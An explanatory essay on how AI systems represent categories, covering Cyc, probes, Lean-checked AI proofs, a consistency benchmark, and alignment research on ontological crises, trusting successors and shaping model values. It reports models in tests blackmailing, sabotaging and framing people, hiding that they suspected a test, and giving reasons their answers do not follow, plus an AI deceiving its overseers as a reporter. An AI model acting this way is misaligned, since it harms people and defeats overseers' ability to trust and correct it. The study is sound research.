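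Categories arise in a similar way. The model has too few weights to treat every possible sentence separately, so it predicts better if it handles cats, dogs and horses partly with the same weights. What it learns about feeding dogs then helps it predict sentences about feeding cats.

This also gets around Lenat's argument that a machine needs common sense before it can read. In his example about the police and the demonstrators, a model that links "they" to the wrong group predicts the following sentences slightly worse, so training pushes it toward the right reading.

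*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) objected that a lot of common sense never appears in text. Hardly anyone writes that people believe cats can breathe, because everyone knows it. When Lenat and Marcus asked ChatGPT whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe, it got the answer wrong. But text contains plenty of indirect evidence that cats breathe, such as advice on what to do when a cat has trouble breathing. A better model can combine this evidence with what it has learned about people's beliefs.

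One way researchers look for learned categories inside a model is with a probe, a simple formula used to estimate a particular fact from the model's internal activity. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained probes on the activity that some place names produced in Meta's Llama 2 models. The probes could then estimate the latitude and longitude of other places.

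A probe might find information that the model never uses, so a stronger test is to change the activity and see whether the model's output changes. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the board. Their probes could read from the model's activity which squares were black, white or empty. When they altered the model's internal record of a square, its predictions changed to moves legal on the altered board.

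A third method doesn't require researchers to list categories in advance. They train a second network to break the model's activity into many patterns, only a few of which are active at once, and then see which texts activate each one. In 2024 Anthropic found a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers amplified this pattern, the model described itself as the bridge.

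Language models do have something like an ontology, but nobody chose its categories or can list them all. Krzanowski and Polak (2022), in *Ontology and AI Paradigms*, call the mismatch between a machine's internal ontology and a person's the "ontological gap", and suggest that it is one reason AI had failed to reach general intelligence. If the gap still exists, it hasn't prevented machines from doing advanced mathematics.

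### What the proofs of 2026 refute

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It holds that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every point where the function equals zero lies on a single line in the complex plane. If true, it would limit how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from its expected value.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that there was no paper, only a four-page note and source code for a computer to check. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

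The proof was a joint achievement. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting toward one where two ideas might work together. It also reports that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Claude is the listed author of a separate paper on the zeros of the zeta function and is credited with the argument and its verification, though a person posed the problem and guided the investigation.

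OpenAI's models have needed less guidance. In October the company released 722 mathematics papers, and its models had worked an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Torres cites a *Quanta* report of 377 results in the release, most of them produced from a single prompt.

These results refute the claim that people must write down a large body of knowledge in formal logic before a machine can learn from text or reason like an expert. Lenat held that view in 1989 but had softened it by 2016, when MIT Technology Review reported that he believed machine learning would be flawed without some hand-coded knowledge. He also said that excelling at chess and Go was very different from holding long conversations that lead people to make decisions involving human life.

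The results don't refute Lenat's broader idea that a machine has to know a great deal in order to discover much. If anything, they support it. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres quotes from *Quanta*, said that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Nearly all of that knowledge came from people who had stated it explicitly, in papers and textbooks. What turned out to be unnecessary was translating it into logic first. (Claude must also have read a good deal of formal mathematics in training, but as one kind of text among many.)

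The proofs also do not show whether a machine needs an explicit model of its own design before its improvements can compound, because Claude was proving theorems rather than redesigning itself.

### Sixteen abilities and an easy exam

Lenat and Marcus had a different objection, that language models could not be trusted. They listed 16 abilities that a trustworthy general AI should have, including deduction, analogy, knowing the limits of its own knowledge, and explaining its answers. They thought the models of 2023 struggled with most of the list, and that any trustworthy system would have to combine a language model with explicit reasoning like Cyc's. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) still defended this view.

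They had good examples. ChatGPT had answered that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. When they asked GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object on a particular date into CycL, the translation looked right at first, but it meant that the date was touching the object.

Explicit reasoning had problems too. Cyc's most general reasoning method, a theorem prover that could in principle handle any question, was so slow that more than a million queries in a row timed out. Lenat admitted in a footnote that his team had quietly turned it off about ten years earlier, with no effect except that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster.

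The best recent test of whether models still make mistakes of the Romeo kind is in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It has 136 questions that most people find easy, plus three variations on each, for example with different names or a different layout. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers, who work at Google, gave each of the 544 versions to 18 models six times. From the results, they calculated how often a model would get all four versions of a question right on four attempts each, which requires 16 correct answers.

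The last column below shows roughly what the 16-answer score would be if each model's errors fell at random.

| Model | One answer right | All 16 right | All 16, if errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

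The five best models averaged 85.8 percent on the stricter measure, a large drop from the 96–98 percent range. Random errors would have caused a much larger drop, but models tend to fail the same questions repeatedly. GPT-6.2 Astra gets nearly every question either right every time or wrong every time, and a user can't fix such consistent errors by asking again.

Models fail less often in ordinary use than on this exam, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of their test models had got wrong. People answered the original questions correctly 90.8 percent of the time, less often than the best models, though nobody tested whether people were consistent.

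Most of the failures have little to do with the knowledge that Lenat wanted to supply. Errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, and knowing everyday facts doesn't help a model count objects. In another 8 percent, the model answered a familiar version of the question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. These errors are closer to what Lenat and Marcus meant when they said that chatbots were remembering rather than reasoning. People make them too. When a question asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people who answered it named a real treaty.

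Several of the 16 abilities can be checked against these results and the year's mathematics.

| Ability | What Lenat and Marcus had in mind | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Countries have borders and Andorra is a country, so Andorra has borders | Models almost always solved the logical deduction questions, the category people found hardest |
| Handling "every" and "there is" | All Swedes have the same king, but they don't all have the same mother | Models write long formal proofs, which depend on this distinction throughout |
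| Explaining an answer | Tracing every step back to its source | Models give reasons, but the answer doesn't always follow from them |
| Knowing its own limits | Presenting a guess as a guess | About four in five failures showed no sign of doubt |
| Seeing and handling objects, where a job requires it | Recognising what is in a scene | Vision is the main weakness in the exam, which didn't test handling |

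The case for this groundwork is strongest on explanation. Cyc can list every rule and fact behind a conclusion, whereas a language model can write a convincing explanation that may not describe how it reached its answer. Kelly and colleagues examined 132 cases, 111 of them from the smallest models, in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple text procedure. In 42 of the 132 cases, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote down a different answer.

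Lenat and Marcus were also right that step-by-step reasoning matters. When Kelly and colleagues made Gemini 4 Carbon reason less before answering, its 16-answer score fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 percent on vision. But the model had learned to do this reasoning, mostly in ordinary language, without anyone writing an inference engine for it.

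### Lean and its library of definitions

Formal logic has done much better in mathematics than it did in Cyc. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. It treats a mathematical statement as a type, much as other languages have types for numbers and text, and a proof as an object of that type. A small program called the kernel checks that the object has that type. This check doesn't depend on where the proof came from or why anyone thought of it.

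Lean's main library, Mathlib, is an ontology in the computing sense. It defines primes, complex numbers and zeta functions, and each definition builds on earlier ones. It also grows the way Lenat hoped Cyc would. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) notes that researchers can reuse the definitions and smaller results that others have added, so Lean gets easier and faster to use as the library grows. Mathematics suits this approach better than everyday life does because its definitions have no exceptions, whereas Cyc had to handle rules that are only usually true.

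Before Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, people had put a formal statement of it into Mathlib, in a project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). In simplified form, the statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The condition about 1 is there because the zeta function goes to infinity at 1, but Lean requires it to have some value everywhere. Details like this matter because, if the definition were slightly wrong, a flawless proof could establish something nobody cares about.

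The day after Alpöge's announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks.

1. Mathlib's statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people had compiled all 17 million lines.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
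4. The proof is valid. Several checkers besides Lean's own accepted it, including two that come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false one.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that the main theorems depend on only three axioms, all standard in Lean. Computers did most of this work, but the first check required people who understood the mathematics.

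Some of these checks are easy to skip. Fewer than half of OpenAI's October papers came with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, warns that code written by AI needs testing before anyone relies on it, and that in many cases nobody had yet tested it systematically. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), Buzzard says that for around 38 of 290 theorems, the Lean code doesn't even state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper presents a proof of a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries, so Lean hasn't checked the conjecture itself. On the other hand, three of the papers turned out to depend on a sign error, and none of those had come with Lean code.

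AI now writes most of the formal proofs too. Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in about the first week of September, and Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, noted that this "hardly caused a stir". *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a leading model can verify their own papers. Three years after GPT-3 produced garbled CycL, models could write fluently in a formal language. The hybrid of neural networks and logic that Lenat and Marcus wanted was in everyday use, though with Lean in place of Cyc.

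### Necessary, useful, or useful for checking

Large language models can reason at an expert level without a hand-built store of formal knowledge, though one might still make them better. A few controlled comparisons have measured the effect, but most used models that are now old.

General language models can now solve Olympiad geometry problems without a separate logical program, which seemed indispensable in early 2024. That year Google DeepMind published AlphaGeometry, which combined a program that draws logical conclusions from a diagram with a language model that suggests extra points and lines to add. On 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the logical program solved 14 alone, 18 with hand-written rules for adding points, and 25 with the language model. GPT-4 alone solved none. About eighteen months later, in July 2025, general language models from OpenAI and Google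 DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, geometry included, by writing proofs in ordinary language.

Knowledge graphs have helped models answer questions about company data. A knowledge graph is a network of facts in which each link states a relation between two things, such as a customer and a policy, and an ontology specifies which relations are allowed. Juan Sequeda, Dean Allemang and Bryon Jacob (2023) had GPT-4 write database queries to answer questions about insurance. It was right 16 percent of the time with the plain database and 54 percent with a knowledge graph of the same data. In 2024 Allemang and Sequeda also used the ontology to check each query and send faulty ones back for repair. Accuracy rose to 72 percent, and in another 8 percent of cases the system reported that it could not answer. The researchers worked for a company that sells knowledge graphs. The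 gain may be smaller today, because newer models probably need less help.

Structure has mattered less for the memory of AI agents. Prateek Chhikara and colleagues (2025) tested their own memory system, Mem0, on questions about long conversations. With memories stored as short notes, the model answered about 67 percent correctly. Adding a graph of the people and things mentioned raised this only to about 68 percent. Giving the model the whole conversation instead raised it to about 73 percent but took much longer, so the notes were useful for saving time.

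Formal knowledge that makes up for a model's weakness is likely to lose its value as models improve, as Sutton would predict. Checking is different because a checker doesn't have to be as capable as the system it checks. Lean's kernel, for example, could not have found any part of the Riemann proof. Checking also becomes more valuable as models produce more than people can referee, such as 250,000 pages.

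Lenat and Marcus described an earlier case of the same division of labour. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, statistical methods found correlations between patients' mutations and their diseases, most of which were meaningless. Cyc then searched for a causal chain that could explain each one. For a mutation linked to early osteoporosis, the chain implied that the patient should also have slightly raised vitamin D, which the researchers could look up. Cyc worked far faster this way than when generating causal chains without a correlation to explain.

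A formal check still depends on people agreeing about what the symbols mean. In the post on Proofs and Prompts, Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" because he hasn't studied the proofs himself. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome the idea of formalizing the whole subject, but warn that doing it badly would probably "do lasting damage".

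Outside mathematics and some kinds of software, there are few agreed definitions to check against. An AI system that designs its successor could use Lean to prove that faster training code gives the same results as the old code, but not that the successor has better judgement, because nobody has written a formal definition of good judgement.

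## Why does control of a self-improving system raise a problem about ontologies?

A system models the world using a set of categories, which AI safety researchers call its ontology, and a goal about the world has to use some of those categories. If people give a system a goal about atoms, and it later stops modelling the world in terms of atoms, it needs some way to work out what the goal now refers to.

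Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this problem an ontological crisis. He imagined a machine built to keep a room at a steady temperature, defined as a certain amount of movement among atoms. When the machine learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal no longer has an obvious meaning.

A programmer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the machine's own inputs, such as a reward signal, because those stay the same whatever the machine believes. De Blanc rejected this because people care about the world, and the signal is only a proxy for it. EURISKO's rule H59 was an earlier example of how easily a program can raise its score without achieving anything.

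### The diamond machine

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, use the example of a machine whose goal is to make diamond. Diamond seems easy to define, as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. *Ontology identification problem*, on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others explained such problems, describes what could go wrong.

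Suppose the programmers know only the chemistry of 1900. The machine's model of the world lists every atom, with a number for its element and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. Carbon's number is 6, so the goal is a short piece of code that counts the atoms numbered 6 that are bonded to exactly four others numbered 6. When the machine later finds evidence that atoms consist of smaller particles, it might respond in several ways.

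- It adopts a model made of particles. Nothing in this model has the label 6, so the code counts no diamonds in any possible future, and the machine has no reason to prefer one plan to another.
- Its programmers have allowed it only models made of atoms. The simplest one that fits the evidence may be a giant computer, built of old-fashioned atoms, that simulates particle physics and feeds the results to the machine's camera. The machine then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary world outside the simulation.
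- It redefines carbon as an atom whose nucleus has six protons, and goes on making diamonds.

The third response is common sense, but according to Arbital, there was no known general formula that would produce it. It also leaves open whether diamond made of carbon-14 should count. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two extra neutrons and slowly decays into nitrogen. Someone who wants a ring might not mind the decay, while someone who wants diamonds to last a million years would. The original goal can't settle this, because the people who wrote it had never heard of neutrons. Arbital compares this to deciding how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some of the mental abilities of people but not others.

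A machine that improves itself would probably run into this problem long before it discovered any new physics. Suppose it saves memory by recording each crystal as a shape and a density instead of listing the atoms. Its beliefs about diamond haven't changed, but the code that counts carbon atoms by looking for 6s no longer finds any.

The machine could ask its programmers what they meant, which seems the best answer in most cases. But Arbital points out that the machine must then be able to identify its programmers in a model of the world where they, too, are made of atoms.

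### De Blanc's translation

De Blanc suggested carrying a goal over by finding the closest match between the old model and the new one. He considered simple models with a limited number of states. When the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with certain probabilities, and each state produces certain observations. The old and new models share the same possible actions and observations.

1. Write out both models as tables of probabilities.
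2. Make a trial dictionary from new states to old ones, and another from old to new. An entry can be split, for example half one state and half another.
3. Use each model to predict the other. Translate a new state into the old model, apply an action there, translate the result back, and compare it with what the new model predicts. Do the same in the other direction, and compare the predicted observations too.
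4. Add up the errors. De Blanc used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.
5. Adjust the dictionaries until no small change reduces the total.
6. Give each new state the average value of the old states it translates into.

He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best translation from ten runs. The last row shows the result of applying the same translation to a different goal.

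| New square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square it translates into | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about half each | 3 | 4 |
| Value if the goal was old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value if the goal was old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect, but the translation is imperfect. A step to the right from new square 3 leads to square 4, yet a prediction made through the old model gives only a 36 percent chance of landing there and about a 50 percent chance of landing at the end of the corridor.

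The last row shows a more basic difficulty, which is that the method compares the structure of two models without considering the reason for the goal. In the old corridor, square 3 was both the third from the left and the second from the right. In the new one these are different squares, and the method favours the second from the right. If the agent's owner had wanted it third from the left, perhaps because there was a light switch on the wall, the method could not take that into account.

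De Blanc described his method as ad hoc and hoped it would prompt further work. The method works only for models of this kind and would take too much computation for large ones. It also doesn't cover a machine that gets new sensors, as a self-improving machine presumably would.

### Trusting a successor

Even a machine that understands its goal perfectly could lose control of the future by building a successor that doesn't share that goal. Soares and Fallenstein call reasoning about a more intelligent agent "Vingean reflection", after Vinge's point that a superhuman mind is hard to predict. The machine can't work out in advance everything its successor will do, so it has to judge how the successor reasons in general.

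Suppose a self-improving machine, like the Gödel machine, approves a successor only if it can prove that doing so is safe. The machine and its successor use the same formal system, *T*, a set of axioms and rules that includes ordinary arithmetic. The first machine might try to reason as follows.

1. My successor will take an action only if it has proved in *T* that the action is safe.
2. If *T* proves that an action is safe, the action is safe.
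3. So every action my successor takes will be safe.

The machine can check the first step by reading its successor's code, but the argument fails at the second step. Löb's theorem states that if *T* can prove "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true", then *T* can already prove *P*. The machine can therefore take the second step only for actions that *T* can prove safe anyway, so it can't approve the successor's future actions as a group without knowing what they are.

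Choosing a system that proves step 2 for every statement can't fix this either. If *P* is "0 = 1", step 2 becomes "if *T* proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, a system that could prove this about itself could also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

The successor may still be safe. A mathematician can be quite sure that arithmetic is sound without being able to prove it from its axioms, but a machine that accepts only proofs cannot use that kind of confidence.

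One way around the obstacle is to give the first machine a stronger system, *T* plus an axiom that *T* is sound. It can then approve a successor that uses *T*, but that successor can't approve another that uses *T*. Ten such axioms, each stating that the system before it is sound, would allow ten generations of successors. Each would have a weaker logic than its predecessor, which conflicts with the aim of self-improvement. Soares and Fallenstein reported other partial solutions, but only in toy models.

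Another approach is to stop requiring certainty. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't show that such agents would preserve their goals. The paper sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties from one version to the next. This is theoretical progress, but it is still far from a method for checking a real successor. Soares and Fallenstein had also warned that many of the old difficulties carry over into early versions of probabilistic logic.

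A commenter on *Seeking collaborators*, a post about this line of research, prefers to assume a "fixed meta level", a part of the learning algorithm that the AI cannot change. Lenat did something similar when he prevented EURISKO from changing a small part of its own code. This may make safety easier to argue for, but it rules out improvements to the fixed part.

In practice, developers test how the successor behaves. This works well for a few generations but becomes very demanding over many. For a goal to have a 99 percent chance of surviving a thousand rewrites, each rewrite can have at most about a 1 in 100,000 chance of spoiling it. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 cases, a tester needs about 300,000 cases without a single failure, and those cases must resemble the situations the system will face. Tests may also measure the wrong thing. Wang, Piękos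 and colleagues' *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports that a coding agent's benchmark scores were a poor guide to how its descendants would perform. Such scores also seem unlikely to show whether those descendants will keep the agent's goals.

### The Soares and Fallenstein agenda

Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein's paper set out the research programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where they worked. Six supporting papers covered these problems, according to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).

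| Problem | Question |
|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | How can an agent learn about a world that contains it, and find the things its goal is about? |
| Decision theory | What would happen if the agent did something that it will not in fact do? |
| Logical uncertainty | How confident should an agent be in a conclusion it hasn't had time to work out? |
| Vingean reflection | How can an agent trust a more intelligent successor? |
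| Corrigibility | How can an agent be made to accept correction? |
| Value learning | How can an agent learn what people value? |

The diamond machine belongs to the first problem and Löb's theorem to the fourth. Soares and Fallenstein chose topics that few people were studying and that would be risky to leave to an AI. If a machine has an incentive to deceive its programmers, for example, they can hardly rely on it to design a fix.

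They claimed that designing a safe superintelligent agent has "theoretical prerequisites" beyond those for designing an unsafe one. They thought an agent built to solve the wrong problem might well become superintelligent before this research was done. The success of language models therefore doesn't refute them, because they had warned about capable systems arriving before the theory.

Soares and Fallenstein's best argument for the theory was an analogy with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described perfect play as a search through a tree of possible moves. No computer could finish that search, but the description let programmers understand what their practical programs were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of general intelligence.

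In a comment on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, one early reader argued that no one could develop a useful theory of safety before there were advanced machines to study. The reader thought that safety and capability had to develop together, and had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable. The reader's prediction seems right about where most of the useful evidence would come from. MIRI moved partway in this direction when its *New paper* (2016) announced a second agenda, on machine-learning systems, which was to take about half of its researchers' time.

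### Networks without explicit goals

A language model has no line of code that counts 6s, and it doesn't use a proof to approve its successor. A commenter on Arbital's page argued that the diamond problem arises mostly from the choice of example, which leads people to write down a model of the world and point to the diamonds in it. A system that had learned from experience what "programmer" means could use the same ability to identify programmers under a new theory of physics.

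I think this objection largely succeeds against the original form of the problem. But the commenter also accepted that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real difficulty. With a trained network, people no longer have to write the goal in the machine's categories, but they have to find out which categories it has learned.

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu gave this difficulty its best-known form in 2021, also using a diamond as the example. An AI guards the diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A thief could steal the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The AI's model of the world may distinguish the photograph from the real diamond, but a person watching the screen can't. People could train a second program, a "reporter", to answer questions about whether the diamond is still there. The reporter might answer from the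 AI's model of the world, or it might give whatever answer a person watching the screen would give. Both kinds of reporter answer correctly in every case that people can check, so they would score equally well in training on those cases.

A comment on *Implications of automated ontology identification* suggests that a strong preference for simplicity in training could rule out the honest reporter, because it may have to translate from a very large and sophisticated predictor. Researchers might hope for the opposite, that training would favour the honest reporter because it is simpler.

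### Reading a model's concepts in 2026

Researchers have recently become better at this kind of translation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a language model. The first turns a list of numbers from the model's internal activity into a description in ordinary language. The second estimates the original numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the estimate is accurate, so the description has to carry information about what the model was representing.

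When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. In another test, AI agents that used the method were better than agents without it at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

The two copies work much like de Blanc's two dictionaries and have a similar weakness. A successful round trip shows that the description preserves information, but not that its words mean what a human reader thinks they mean, because the two copies could in principle end up using a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their training doesn't explicitly reward readable or faithful explanations, and they checked their case studies with other methods.

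A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out concepts from a model's middle layers. It estimates how small changes in a layer's activity would affect the model's later output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by sorting the activity into clusters and mostly discarding those that gave poor readings. Their version identified the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, though they present the work as preliminary.

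Some evidence also suggests that the translation may be easier than researchers had feared. According to a summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire examined an open model called Qwen3-32B and found that about 90 percent of its neurons seemed to have one main function, while only 2 to 4 percent looked like arbitrary mixtures. He disputes the view, which many have held, that a typical neuron mixes unrelated concepts. If he is right, a network's ontology is made of fairly sensible units, but researchers could know what most neurons do and still not know what the model is trying to achieve.

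However, the leading teams have become less ambitious. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole models and turned to solving particular safety problems (Nanda, Smith et al., *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Part of the reason is urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people learn less from reading what it writes.

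### What a model learns from being trained to behave

Developers mostly give models values by training them on examples, which may fit several categories at once. A model trained not to blackmail anyone in a thousand invented stories may have learned to act ethically, or only to recognise that kind of story.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared what carries over from several kinds of training. They put an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to reach its goal.

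| Training examples | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Behaving well in similar situations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with explicit ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The first set of examples showed the right behaviour in nearly the same situations as the test, yet it helped least. The last set was quite different from the test because the user had the dilemma and Claude only gave advice. It worked as well as 28 times as much text about situations similar to the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. In a separate experiment, documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the rate of blackmail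 from 65 to 19 percent.

These results suggest that giving reasons helps a model learn the category people had in mind. A commenter on *Claude is now alignment pretrained* describes such training as a pointer, because human writing already contains a great deal about human values and training only needs to direct the model to that knowledge. This is a much more promising starting point than the diamond machine's, but training can still direct the model to the wrong thing. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of its good behaviour was tied to the Claude character. They also caution that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations.

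Seven months later, Lindsey, who worked at the same company, gave a less encouraging view. He wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious kind of training generalised badly. But a company can't assume it has found the right kind of training just because one set of tests went well.

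AI can already do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

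That weakens Soares and Fallenstein's case for having people do the safety research, at least for faults that people can already measure. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose such faults so that they could test fixes against a benchmark instead of relying on fallible human judgment. By contrast, they say, people could miss an AI researcher's mistakes when it tries to find out what a model knows but doesn't report, as in the vault example.
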